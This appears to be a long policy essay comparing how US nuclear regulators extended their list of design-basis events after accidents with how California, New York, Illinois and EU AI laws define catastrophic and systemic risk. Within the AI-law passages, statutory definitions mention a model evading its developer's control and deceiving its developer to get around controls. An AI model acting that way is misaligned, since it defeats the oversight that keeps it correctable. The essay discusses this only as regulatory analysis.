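Regulators worried about the assumption long before they acted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* dates the concern to the mid-1960s and describes the 1970s as a decade of unproductive study and counter-study by the regulator and industry. Nuclear Regulatory Commission records list an Atomic Energy Commission report from September 1973 and a four-volume staff report issued from April 1978 to March 1980.

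By the Union's count, three such failures then occurred in June 1980 and two more in February 1983. The first three were successive failed attempts to shut down one reactor at Browns Ferry, where 76 of 185 control rods did not go fully in at first. The other two were at the Salem plant in New Jersey, where both duplicate circuit breakers stuck and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand.

The NRC issued its rule on 26 June 1984. Pressurised water reactors must have equipment that automatically stops the turbine and starts a backup supply of cooling water. This equipment must be separate from the normal trip system and of a different kind, because a second breaker of the same kind could stick for the same reason. Some pressurised water designs also need a second way to trip the reactor. Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to insert the rods, a system for injecting a neutron-absorbing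 liquid, and an automatic trip for the pumps that circulate water through the core.

Raughley and Lanik, of the NRC's research office, later compared the rule's results with what the agency had expected and concluded that the rule had reduced the risk effectively. The Union argues that the rule came too late, because other measures had already reduced the hazard. The comparison alone can't settle this disagreement, because the results would also include the improvement from those other measures.

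### Station blackout

The NRC adopted a rule on station blackout without a nuclear accident prompting it. WASH-1400 had identified station blackout as a potentially important cause of core damage, and later studies examined how often the grid and the emergency diesels failed. The NRC proposed the rule in March 1986 and issued it as section 50.63 on 21 June 1988.

Each plant must be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover from it. The time depends on how many backup power sources the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the plant is likely to lose the grid, and how quickly engineers are likely to restore it. For most plants this came to four or eight hours. The rule therefore covers blackouts only up to the specified time and relies on someone restoring power by then.

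### Fires and explosions after 11 September

Argonne National Laboratory studied accidental aircraft crashes, including fires from spilled fuel, for the NRC in 1982. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had to consider deliberate crashes. On 25 February 2002 it ordered operators to prepare for the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. It made this requirement a regulation on 27 March 2009.

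Operators must have strategies to keep or restore the cooling of the core, the containment and the spent fuel pools. The rule is based on the damage, so it can apply whether an airliner, a bomb or an industrial accident caused it. However, the task force found that the NRC had set no specific quality requirements for the equipment used in these strategies.

A second rule, published on 12 June 2009, required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a deliberate crash by a large commercial aircraft and to include features that would limit the damage with less reliance on operators.

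### How long the additions took

| Event added | Earlier official treatment | Accident, failure or attack | Regulation issued | Years since earlier treatment | Years since accident, failure or attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | February 1971 | 22 March 1975 | 19 November 1980 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| Failure to shut down | September 1973 | June 1980 | 26 June 1984 | 10.8 | 4.0 |
| Station blackout | October 1975 | None | 21 June 1988 | 12.7 | None |
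| Hydrogen from a badly damaged core | October 1975 | 28 March 1979 | 2 December 1981 (first stage); 25 January 1985 (second stage) | 6.1; 9.3 | 2.7; 5.8 |
| Loss of large areas to fire or explosion | June 1982 (accidental crashes) | 11 September 2001 | 27 March 2009 | 26.8 | 7.5 |

The length of each delay depends on which document counts as the start. If the concern about failure to shut down dates from the mid-1960s, for example, the rule on it took almost 20 years. Protection can also improve before or after the date of a regulation. Operators were already acting on the 2002 order seven years before the matching regulation, whereas many plants needed years after 1980 to comply with Appendix R.

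Even so, every one of these events appeared in some official document at least six years before the NRC regulated it. In four of the five cases, an accident, an equipment failure or an attack came before the rule. The exception was station blackout, which the NRC took nearly 13 years to regulate. The NRC already had the idea in every case, so a deadline for deciding what to do about identified events would have helped more than a better method of imagining accidents.

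### When a new event binds existing plants

A backfit is a new requirement imposed on a plant that already has its licence. Under the backfit rule, section 50.109 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC must normally show that a backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. A measure with only a small benefit therefore fails even if it is cheap.

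The NRC estimated, for example, that the blackout rule would cost about $60 million and spare the public roughly 145,000 person-rem, a unit that adds up the radiation doses of everyone exposed. That is about $410 per person-rem, well below the $1,000 that the agency used as a guide at the time. If the NRC had judged blackouts ten times less likely to damage a core, the rule would have cost more than $4,100 per person-rem, and the case for it would have been far weaker. The result therefore depends on an estimate of frequency, which is hardest to make for events that have rarely or never happened.

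The rule has three exceptions, under which the NRC doesn't have to weigh costs against benefits:

- The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, with existing rules or orders, or with its operator's written commitments.
- The change is necessary for adequate protection of the public.
- The NRC is defining or redefining how much protection counts as adequate.

The compliance exception is little help with a new event, because no existing requirement covers it. The NRC intended the exception for plants that had failed to meet a known standard through an omission or a factual mistake, and said that a new interpretation of an old rule would not qualify.

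Adequate protection is the more powerful exception, and a court case helped define its limits. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down the 1985 version of the backfit rule because its wording could have let the NRC consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC reissued the rule on 6 June 1988, about two weeks before it published the blackout rule.

After the September 2001 attacks, the NRC used the exception to require all operating plants to prepare for large fires and explosions. Miller and colleagues write that the NRC had effectively redefined adequate protection in response to a changed threat, and they call such changes normal and reasonable but infrequent. The NRC instead classed the 2009 aircraft rule as a safety enhancement and applied it to new designs. Owners of older plants therefore had to plan for the aftermath of an airliner crash, but did not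 have to assess whether their buildings should be stronger.

There is a good argument for testing the cost of new measures, since the NRC later removed some that it had rushed through after Three Mile Island. But the Atomic Energy Act doesn't define adequate protection, so the commissioners can largely decide which events are exempt from the test. The NRC can treat two events of similar severity differently by describing one as a matter of adequate protection and the other as an improvement.

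### The list of adversaries

Nuclear security has its own version of the design basis, the design basis threat, which describes the attackers that an operator must be able to defend against. Section 73.1 covers radiological sabotage and the theft or diversion of nuclear material. The public text describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, may work in several teams and may have help from an insider. It also includes cyberattacks and vehicle bombs on land and water. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret.

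NRC staff review intelligence from agencies such as the FBI and the CIA and recommend changes, and the commissioners decide. As with accidents, the NRC has tended to add threats after events. In February 1993, a man drove his car through a gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building. Later that month, terrorists exploded a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC added vehicle bombs in August 1994. In April 2003, by order, it again strengthened the threat that plants must defend against. Congress told it in 2005 to revise the rule and consider a set of specific dangers, and it issued the present version in March 2007.

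The 2007 rule left out attacks from the air. The NRC argued that other parts of the government were responsible for stopping a hijacked aircraft, and that the threat should include only what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. A federal appeals court upheld this in 2009. A 1967 regulation also exempts applicants from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States. Both exclusions are based on who should provide the defence, so they are little indication of how likely the attacks are. An operator can follow the whole list and still be exposed to an attack that the government fails to stop.

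The same reasoning creates a risk that the industry will influence the list by arguing that a threat would cost too much to resist. *Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (2006), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, examined the April 2003 revision. It found that the number of attackers and some other important elements generally matched what the NRC's threat specialists had first recommended, but other elements did not. The staff had changed some recommendations after hearing from the industry, which objected to including certain weapons.

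NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The investigators did not disprove this, but they concluded that the process made the list appear to reflect what the industry considered feasible to defend against. They recommended that the threat specialists no longer collect industry feedback and that the commissioners have explicit criteria for their decisions. Operators could still object to the cost, but the commissioners could see the original, unadjusted threat assessment.

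### The rewrite ordered in 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists deadlines of nine months for proposed rules and 18 months for final rules. The order also calls for "stringent thresholds" for when the NRC can demand design changes after construction has begun, which could make it harder to require changes to a half-built reactor in response to a newly recognised event.

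The rewrite had not removed any of the five additions by early October 2026. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the first major change to reactor regulations under the order lets applicants reuse data from government demonstration reactors. The NRC says the change does not alter any underlying requirement.

The larger proposal of July 2026 would use frequency thresholds to sort events but keep the existing treatment of station blackout and failure to shut down. The NRC considered moving such events into the design basis but decided that experience had shown they could be handled less strictly. Under the accompanying guidance, as the NRC presented it in August, analysts could use realistic assumptions for events beyond the design basis, provided they examined the main uncertainties and any point at which a small change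 would make the outcome suddenly much worse. Events in the lowest frequency category would get no regulatory treatment unless a regulation specifically required them to be evaluated. Because station blackout and failure to shut down have their own regulations, they would not be removed just for being infrequent.

The proposal would narrow an older item, the control rod accidents in Criterion 28. The NRC's March 2026 schedule also includes a rule to rescind functions of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its independent expert panel. Without the committee's reviews, fewer outsiders could notice that an event is missing from the list.

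A separate security proposal, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), would replace many prescriptive rules with performance-based ones and save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry. Its summary of major provisions mentions no change to the listed adversaries. In *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than Three Mile Island did, and that owners could rely on local police for an armed response. If this reading is right, the listed adversaries would stay the same, but operators would have a weaker duty to stop them. The NRC maintains that the changes would preserve protection against credible threats.

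The clearest reduction concerns aircraft impacts. It comes mainly from a different order, Executive Order 14270, which requires expiry dates for certain regulations. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the 2009 requirement to assess a deliberate airliner impact will lapse after a year unless the agency extends it. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) gives the date as 8 April 2027 and says an extension could last up to five years.

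Because the NRC classified the rule as an enhancement in 2009, it saw no general need to show that the public would still have adequate protection without the rule. It added that airport security and stronger cockpit doors had made an attack by aircraft less likely, that applicants must still consider aircraft hazards when choosing a site, and that the rule on large fires and explosions will remain.

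Several commenters on the change objected that plans for responding to a fire are no substitute for a design that withstands the impact. The NRC conceded that the two rules have "slightly different objectives", since the aircraft rule limits damage through the design, with less action by operators, while the other relies on strategies for dealing with damage afterwards. If the aircraft rule lapses, designers of new reactors will no longer have to make the aircraft impact assessment, and the plants may depend more heavily on their staff after an attack.

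## What did Fukushima show about events left off the list?

The design basis for the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan included tsunamis, but the designers assumed a wave about a quarter as high as the one that arrived on 11 March 2011.

A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid that afternoon. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started as intended. The tsunami began to flood the site about 40 minutes later and disabled 12 of the 13 generators, leaving five of the six reactors in station blackout. Without power, the operators eventually could not cool three reactors. Their fuel melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them.

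### The estimates before the wave

The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated the possible height of a tsunami several times before the accident. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) gives the results in metres above the plant's reference sea level. The ground around the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

| Year | Basis of the figure | Height in metres |
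|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami at a port 50 km away | 3.122 |
| 2002 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 at the seawater pumps; up to 15.7 on the main site |
| 2008–2009 | Trial calculation based on the Jōgan earthquake of the year 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
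| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 at the shore; up to 15.5 on the site |

The tsunami damaged the tide gauge, so TEPCO (2011) estimated the wave's height at the shore by simulation. The depth of the flood is more certain because the water left marks on the buildings. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* reports a depth of about 4 to 5 metres around most of the seaward side of the main buildings.

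Accounts of the accident differ on the tsunami height the plant was designed for. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* gives 5.7 metres as the height regulation had prepared it for. According to the IAEA, the licensed height was still 3.122 metres. TEPCO had voluntarily made later estimates and raised some pumps in response, but the regulator never formally reviewed them, so the official design basis stayed the same for 45 years.

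### Was the wave unforeseeable?

TEPCO had reasons for not acting on its highest estimates. No magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima. The civil engineers' method, which was the accepted national standard, did not place an earthquake in that part of the trench, and a government disaster council had also declined to assume one there. Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible in the trench, and the evidence about the Jōgan earthquake was incomplete. TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review the question in 2009 and set up its own working group in August 2010, but it added no interim protection.

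In *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) point out that a 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis had already listed the Jōgan tsunami and cited 19 studies of it. When engineers consider periods of thousands of years, as they do for nuclear plants, they should assume the largest known earthquake in a region could happen anywhere along the coast.

The site made the record of past tsunamis harder to read. When TEPCO built the plant, it cut a natural bluff down from about 30 metres to 10. The company later looked for sediment from old tsunamis and found some north of the plant but none to the south. A Japanese seismologist remarked that nobody should expect a record of great tsunami damage where a high cliff used to stand.

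TEPCO didn't need to foresee a magnitude 9 earthquake, which probably surprised most experts, to foresee the flood. In 2008 it modelled a magnitude 8.3 earthquake and calculated that water could reach as high as 15.7 metres at the site. By then, the dispute was about whether the assumed earthquake was plausible enough to justify spending money.

Choosing events by frequency might not have put the tsunami on the list. A trial calculation that TEPCO presented in 2006 gave a tsunami above 10 metres a frequency of between 10<sup>−5</sup> and 10<sup>−6</sup> a year. TEPCO did not regard this as the actual frequency, but it would have put the wave beyond the design basis under the Canadian boundaries described earlier. Even at the higher figure, the chance of such a wave in 40 years is about 1 in 2,500. The estimate was probably too low, though the plant may have been extraordinarily unlucky.

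A wave of about the same height reached the Onagawa plant, about 120 km to the north. Engineers there had estimated a likely maximum of only 3 metres in 1968, but they also considered the older tsunamis and chose to build at 14.8 metres. The ground sank by a metre in the earthquake, but the main wave still stayed below the site. The comparison is slightly unfair to TEPCO, because Onagawa's engineers had a warning that TEPCO lacked. The IAEA notes that historical tsunamis had been much higher on Onagawa's part of the coast, where narrow inlets amplify the waves.

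Japanese courts have disagreed about who should have foreseen the disaster. In June 2022, the Supreme Court called it unforeseeable and rejected residents' claims for compensation, though it accepted that the experts' tsunami predictions were credible, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023). A month later, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO more than 13 trillion yen in a shareholder lawsuit. The judges found that TEPCO could have avoided the accident by making the main buildings and equipment watertight, which would have taken about two years, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022).

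The Japan Times (2025) reported in March that the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittal of two of the executives on criminal charges, and JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* reports that the shareholders lost their award on appeal. These rulings limit personal liability, but they don't show that regulators were right to leave the design basis alone. A credible warning can justify waterproofing a generator room even if it isn't strong enough evidence to convict anyone of negligence.

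Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, knew that TEPCO's tsunami estimate had nearly doubled in 2002. It did not ask for the calculations, and Japanese officials reported that it had no authority to change the design basis of a licensed plant. In 2006 it told operators to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but it did not expect to finish the tsunami part of the checks until 2016. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, TEPCO reported its 2009 estimate to the agency on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident.

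### The American "patchwork"

The NRC asked Miller and five other senior staff members to find out what the accident meant for American plants. In July 2011, after about 90 days' work, they concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and that plants could safely continue to operate. But they also found that decades of separate additions had left a "patchwork" of requirements and voluntary measures.

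An accident like Fukushima would involve the design-basis rules on floods, the separate rule on station blackout and the voluntary guidelines for a melting core, which had gaps between them. Under the NRC's guide, operators estimating how long a blackout might last had to consider high winds and snow but not earthquakes or floods. The guide therefore didn't cover a single natural event that could destroy both the grid connection and the backup generators. Plants had portable equipment for large fires and explosions, which operators had to store about 90 metres from the area that might be damaged, but they didn't have to protect it from floods or have enough for more than one reactor.

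The task force also found weaknesses in the design basis for floods. Reactors on the same site sometimes had different design floods because the NRC had licensed them at different times. Some operators relied too heavily on sandbags and temporary walls. Plants on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts had no tsunami analysis in their licensing documents, although the task force did not expect a tsunami to cause their worst flood.

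Its first recommendation was a "logical, systematic, and coherent regulatory framework" that balanced risk estimates with defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The NRC would gather its rules on station blackout, failure to shut down and similar events into a new category called "extended design-basis" requirements, with its own quality standards. The framework would give the commissioners a consistent way to decide which events needed rules and how strict those rules should be, but it would not add or remove any requirement by itself.

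The task force proposed four steps:

- a policy statement making the extended requirements an essential part of adequate protection;
- a new regulation to put the framework into effect;
- changes to the guidelines for weighing costs and benefits, which hardly mentioned defence in depth;
- a review of the weaknesses that operators had found in earlier voluntary studies of their plants, to see whether any called for new rules.

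A separate recommendation would have required operators to reconfirm their earthquake and flood hazards every ten years and to update the design basis if necessary.

### How the first recommendation failed

The NRC dealt with more urgent measures first. In December 2013, its staff offered the commissioners a much smaller version of the framework. Its three "improvement activities" were to create a category of "design-basis extension" events, issue a policy statement on defence in depth, and set clearer rules on when the agency could rely on voluntary industry measures. The new category would guide how the NRC wrote future rules, but it would not reopen the treatment of existing plants or start a new search for missing events. The staff said the public would remain adequately protected if the commissioners did nothing.

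The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (2014) shows that the proposal lost support from both directions. Commissioner George Apostolakis, a specialist in risk assessment, thought it fell far short of what the task force had wanted. The staff meant to rely on existing programmes to identify new events and gave no guidance on which events belonged in the category. He wanted a systematic search using risk assessments of individual plants, and cited Indian Point in New York, where two sister reactors turned out to have different levels and sources of risk.

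Kristine Svinicki opposed all three activities. She argued that the response to Fukushima had shown the existing system worked, and that the changes would take staff away from more useful safety work. She also objected to the staff creating the category through internal guidance, which she said would let them redefine adequate protection without the public process that federal law requires for new regulations.

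William Magwood said that people had mistaken the description "patchwork" for an insult. He called a category between design-basis events and everything else "pointless, extraneous, and confusing", because operators would prepare for its events just as they would for other events beyond the design basis.

William Ostendorff supported the plan as a modest improvement. He said the staff had struggled to decide what quality standards should apply to new equipment for a long blackout, and that such guidance would have made the decision clearer. The chairman, Allison Macfarlane, saw merit in the category but worried that it would not solve the problems at existing plants. She wanted to fold the work into a broader project on risk management.

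Industry representatives also objected. Roy Linthicum, who chaired a risk committee for reactor owners, told the commissioners that similar plants could have very different risks. He feared that a generic category would add regulation without letting operators use their own risk assessments to get relief from rules that brought little benefit. Tony Pietrangelo of the Nuclear Energy Institute thought that people could argue over the definition of defence in depth for a very long time. He compared it to adequate protection, which also had no definition, so the commissioners decided it case by case. Companies also warned that they would have less reason to adopt safety measures voluntarily if the NRC began to regulate those measures.

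The Union of Concerned Scientists supported the task force. In 2011 it called for the NRC to extend its regulations to severe accidents, and it later criticised the commissioners for rejecting the task force's first recommendation. As long as the NRC treats protection against these accidents as an extra, that protection will usually have to pass the backfit rule's cost test, which relies on frequency estimates like the one that failed at Fukushima.

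On 19 May 2014, the Commission closed the recommendation without creating the category. It asked the staff to check how well operators were carrying out the most important voluntary measures. It left the other ideas to the risk management project, where it also decided to keep the existing framework in 2016. Svinicki and Ostendorff were right that the NRC could order improvements without a new framework. But their evidence came from the years just after a disaster, when the agency already knew what to fix, so it is weak evidence that the NRC would notice the next event missing from its list in time.

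### The rule on events beyond the design basis

In March 2012, the NRC ordered operators to prepare for a long loss of power after an extreme natural event, and in 2019 it turned the order into a regulation (10 CFR 50.155). Operators must have strategies for a plant that loses all its normal and emergency AC power and, at the same time, normal access to the body of water that takes away its heat. The strategies must keep or restore cooling of the core and the spent fuel, and keep the containment working.

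Operators rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere. They must train the people who would carry out the strategies and have a reliable way to measure the water level in the spent fuel pools. The NRC also moved its rule on large fires and explosions into this section.

The rule assumes a state of damage, whatever the cause, so an operator can't avoid it by arguing that a particular flood is too unlikely. But it requires operators to protect the portable pumps and generators only against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis. If the design-basis flood level is too low, the same water could disable both the emergency generators and the equipment meant to replace them.

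After Fukushima, the NRC made operators recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods. The staff's draft of the final rule required the strategies to work under the new figures where these were higher, but the commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two. They also removed requirements for drills and for enough staff and communications to handle an accident at several reactors. In 2015 the Commission had already rejected a proposal to make the severe accident guidelines compulsory.

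The majority argued that the staff had not justified these requirements under the backfit rule and that the NRC could deal with the new hazard figures plant by plant. Many operators did adapt their strategies. The dissenters, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, wanted a lasting obligation to prepare for the hazards that current science had identified.

### Design extension conditions

The IAEA did adopt a middle category, called design extension conditions. Its reactor design standard, SSR-2/1, issued in 2012 and revised in 2016, requires designers to identify these conditions, which are accidents that are more severe than design-basis accidents or involve additional failures. Some stop short of serious fuel damage, such as a station blackout in which operators keep the core cool. In others the core melts, and the designer has to show that the containment would still limit the release of radioactive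 material.

Designers must derive these conditions from engineering judgment, deterministic analysis and probabilistic analysis. Apostolakis thought this at least suggested a standard for finding the events, whereas the NRC staff's proposal had none. The idea predated 2011. Miller and colleagues noted that Finland already had a category of design extension conditions and that France had two categories of extra "risk reduction" requirements.

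The IAEA has a separate test for the worst outcomes. A plant's design must "practically eliminate" conditions that could lead to a large release of radioactive material, or to a release too early for people to take shelter or leave. A designer can show that such a condition is physically impossible, or show with a high level of confidence that it is extremely unlikely. For example, filling a containment with nitrogen stops hydrogen from burning there. In its guidance, the IAEA warns designers against relying only on a low calculated probability.

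The standard of proof therefore changes from one tier to the next:

| Tier | What the designer has to show | How cautious the analysis must be |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis accident | The plant stays within strict limits on damage and radiation | Conservative assumptions, one additional failure, and credit only for safety-grade equipment |
| Design extension condition without a melted core | The plant can prevent the core from melting | Realistic assumptions, with credit for other equipment that would survive |
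| Design extension condition with a melted core | The containment holds, and any protective measures for the public are limited in area and duration | Realistic assumptions, with attention to uncertainty |
| Practically eliminated condition | The condition is impossible, or extremely unlikely with high confidence | Strong evidence for each condition, because the designer does not plan to contain its effects |

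The tiers let designers protect against more events than they could practically treat as design-basis accidents. But a regulator who accepts realistic assumptions for a blackout has to be confident that the backup pump will survive the event that caused the blackout.

The most demanding test depends on the same kind of judgment that went wrong in Japan. Before 2011, many experts would have said with some confidence that a magnitude 9 earthquake off Fukushima was extremely unlikely. To guard against such mistakes, the revised SSR-2/1 also requires that equipment ultimately needed to prevent a large or early release have an adequate margin to survive natural events worse than those in the design basis.

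IAEA standards bind a country only if it adopts them or accepts the agency's help. Japan had its own rules in 2011, so a better international list would not by itself have changed what TEPCO had to do.

### Reviewing the list every ten years

Many countries also require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. The operator compares the whole plant, including its ageing equipment, staff and hazard analysis, with current standards and knowledge, and then proposes improvements. The operator therefore has to re-examine the flood level it has assumed on a fixed date, even if no accident has drawn attention to it.

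Japan had periodic reviews before the accident, but according to the IAEA, no regulatory framework required operators to reassess all the characteristics of their sites. Reviews help with omitted hazards only if they cover the original assumptions and the regulator can order changes afterwards.

The United States has no general periodic safety review, and the NRC relies on continuous inspection and case-by-case rules. It never adopted the task force's proposal that every operator reconfirm its earthquake and flood hazards every ten years. In 2017 the Commission approved a process in which NRC staff keep collecting new information about natural hazards and decide whether it matters for any plant. Staff could catch an important discovery this way much sooner than a ten-year review would. However, the process makes the agency responsible for noticing a problem, rather than requiring operators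 to show regularly that their figures are still right.

### What the phrase can hide

People often describe the Fukushima accident as "beyond design basis", which is accurate but means only that the wave was higher than 3.122 metres. The phrase obscures the fact that engineers chose that limit in the 1960s. If they had used the same evidence as the engineers at Onagawa and built at 14.8 metres, the same tsunami might have been within the design basis.

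Synolakis and Kânoğlu point out that TEPCO stated its original figure for tsunami height to the nearest millimetre, although nobody can predict a tsunami that accurately even today. Such precision can make a guess look like a measurement, and any higher wave then seems to be outside the engineers' responsibility.

Still, every design needs a stated limit. A wall has to be built to some height, and a larger earthquake or flood is always imaginable. Without a limit, an operator can't know when the work is finished, and an inspector can't show that it is inadequate. Writing the limit down also allows others to criticise it, as anyone could by comparing TEPCO's recorded figure of 3.122 metres with the later estimates.

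This is a good defence of having limits, but it doesn't justify a particular limit or explain why it stayed the same after the evidence changed. What happens just above the limit also matters. Miller and colleagues report that American plant equipment is unlikely to fail until an earthquake is about twice as strong as the one in the design basis. Floods have a "cliff-edge" effect, where a small rise in the water can disable many systems at once. An event could be beyond the design basis at two plants and leave one with a large margin and the other about to lose all its generators.

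## Which hazards do AI laws cover, and how can the laws be extended?

California, New York and Illinois have closed lists of the ways an AI model might cause a catastrophe, and only their legislatures can add to those lists. The European Union has closed lists of banned and high-risk uses, but it also requires developers of the most capable models to look for serious risks that are not on any list.

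A hypothetical accident shows how much this difference matters. Suppose 300 hospitals use the same frontier model to order medicines. After a false report of a shortage, each hospital's copy orders three months' supply of a blood thinner, as the hospital has authorised it to do. Wholesalers run out within a day, and 60 patients at other hospitals die before new stock arrives. There was no attack, the model's orders were not crimes, and the hospitals could have switched it off at any time.

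### Three states with one definition

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition of "catastrophic risk" virtually identical to those of the other two states.

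The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the same size test as California's law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it counts only if the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
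- acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from the model's combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

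The hospital accident kills more than 50 people, but it doesn't fit any of the three routes. Placing a foolish but authorised order is not theft or assault. A developer's lawyers could also dispute the size of the harm by arguing that separate orders from 300 hospitals are not a single incident.

Most of the safety duties in SB 315 depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, summarise its assessments when it releases a model, and pay for an independent audit each year. The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements, so a developer that had never considered medicine orders could pass.

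The original version of New York's law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It covered harm from weapons of mass destruction and from a model acting alone, if the model's conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Under that wording, a prosecutor might conceivably have called the hospital orders reckless. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) preferred this version to California's law because it would also have stopped developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Amendments in 2026 brought New York's law into line with California's, lowering the number of victims required but replacing the broad reference to crimes with a short list.

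### Advice to the state legislatures

SB 53 requires a yearly review of some of its definitions, but not of its list of hazards. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which models and companies the law covers. The department might advise legislators, for example, that the computing threshold for a frontier model, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, is out of date. It doesn't have to consider whether to add a fourth hazard to the three in the definition of "catastrophic risk".

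The department can only recommend changes, even to those three definitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law "lacks updateability" and argues that agencies should be able to set formal standards and hold companies to them. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it similarly wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology develops.

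Illinois requires a broader review. From 1 January 2029, its emergency management agency must report every year on safety incidents and on any "recommended updates to this Act", which could include a new entry in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the first report is due two years after the law takes effect, and the legislature can ignore it. If researchers discovered a new hazard in February 2029, the next scheduled report would be due 11 months later, and legislators would still have to pass a bill.

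The agency may also lack the evidence it needs. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe that one has occurred, but most categories of incident require that somebody has already been hurt. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its numerical parameters, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, late amendments to the state's SB 53 similarly limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm.

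Near misses were often the best early evidence in nuclear power, as when a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse 18 months before Three Mile Island. If one hospital's model emptied a regional warehouse and staff found replacement stock in time, the developer would not have to report the near miss in Illinois, so the agency would have nothing from the developer to include in its annual report.

### The European duty to look for systemic risks

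The EU's AI Act has several lists, two of which are closed lists of uses. Article 5 bans specified practices, and Annex III names uses that count as high-risk, such as certain uses in hiring and education. Companies must meet extra requirements before they sell systems for these high-risk uses.

General-purpose models fall under a separate part of the Act. Article 55 requires developers of models "with systemic risk" to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

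Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by three characteristics. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, due either to the models' reach or to negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't list the ways harm can occur, so a developer can't exclude the hospital accident just because legislators didn't anticipate it.

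However, the wording can be disputed. The developer could point out that a simple stock-control program can also panic-buy, so the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. A regulator could reply that hospitals would let software place such large orders unsupervised only if it was unusually capable. The state definitions can be disputed too, but a developer can at least see that they don't list medicine orders.

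### The Code of Practice step by step

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns this broad duty into a procedure. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, and developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance in another adequate way.

The Safety and Security chapter combines a fixed list with a search. A developer that follows it goes through these steps:

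1. It compiles a list of risks that the model could create and that might be systemic. It works from the five types of harm in the Act's definition, together with examples such as major accidents, harm to critical sectors, harm to public mental health and concentration of power. It has to take into account general research, information about this model and similar ones, serious incidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the Commission's AI Office or its scientific panel has communicated.
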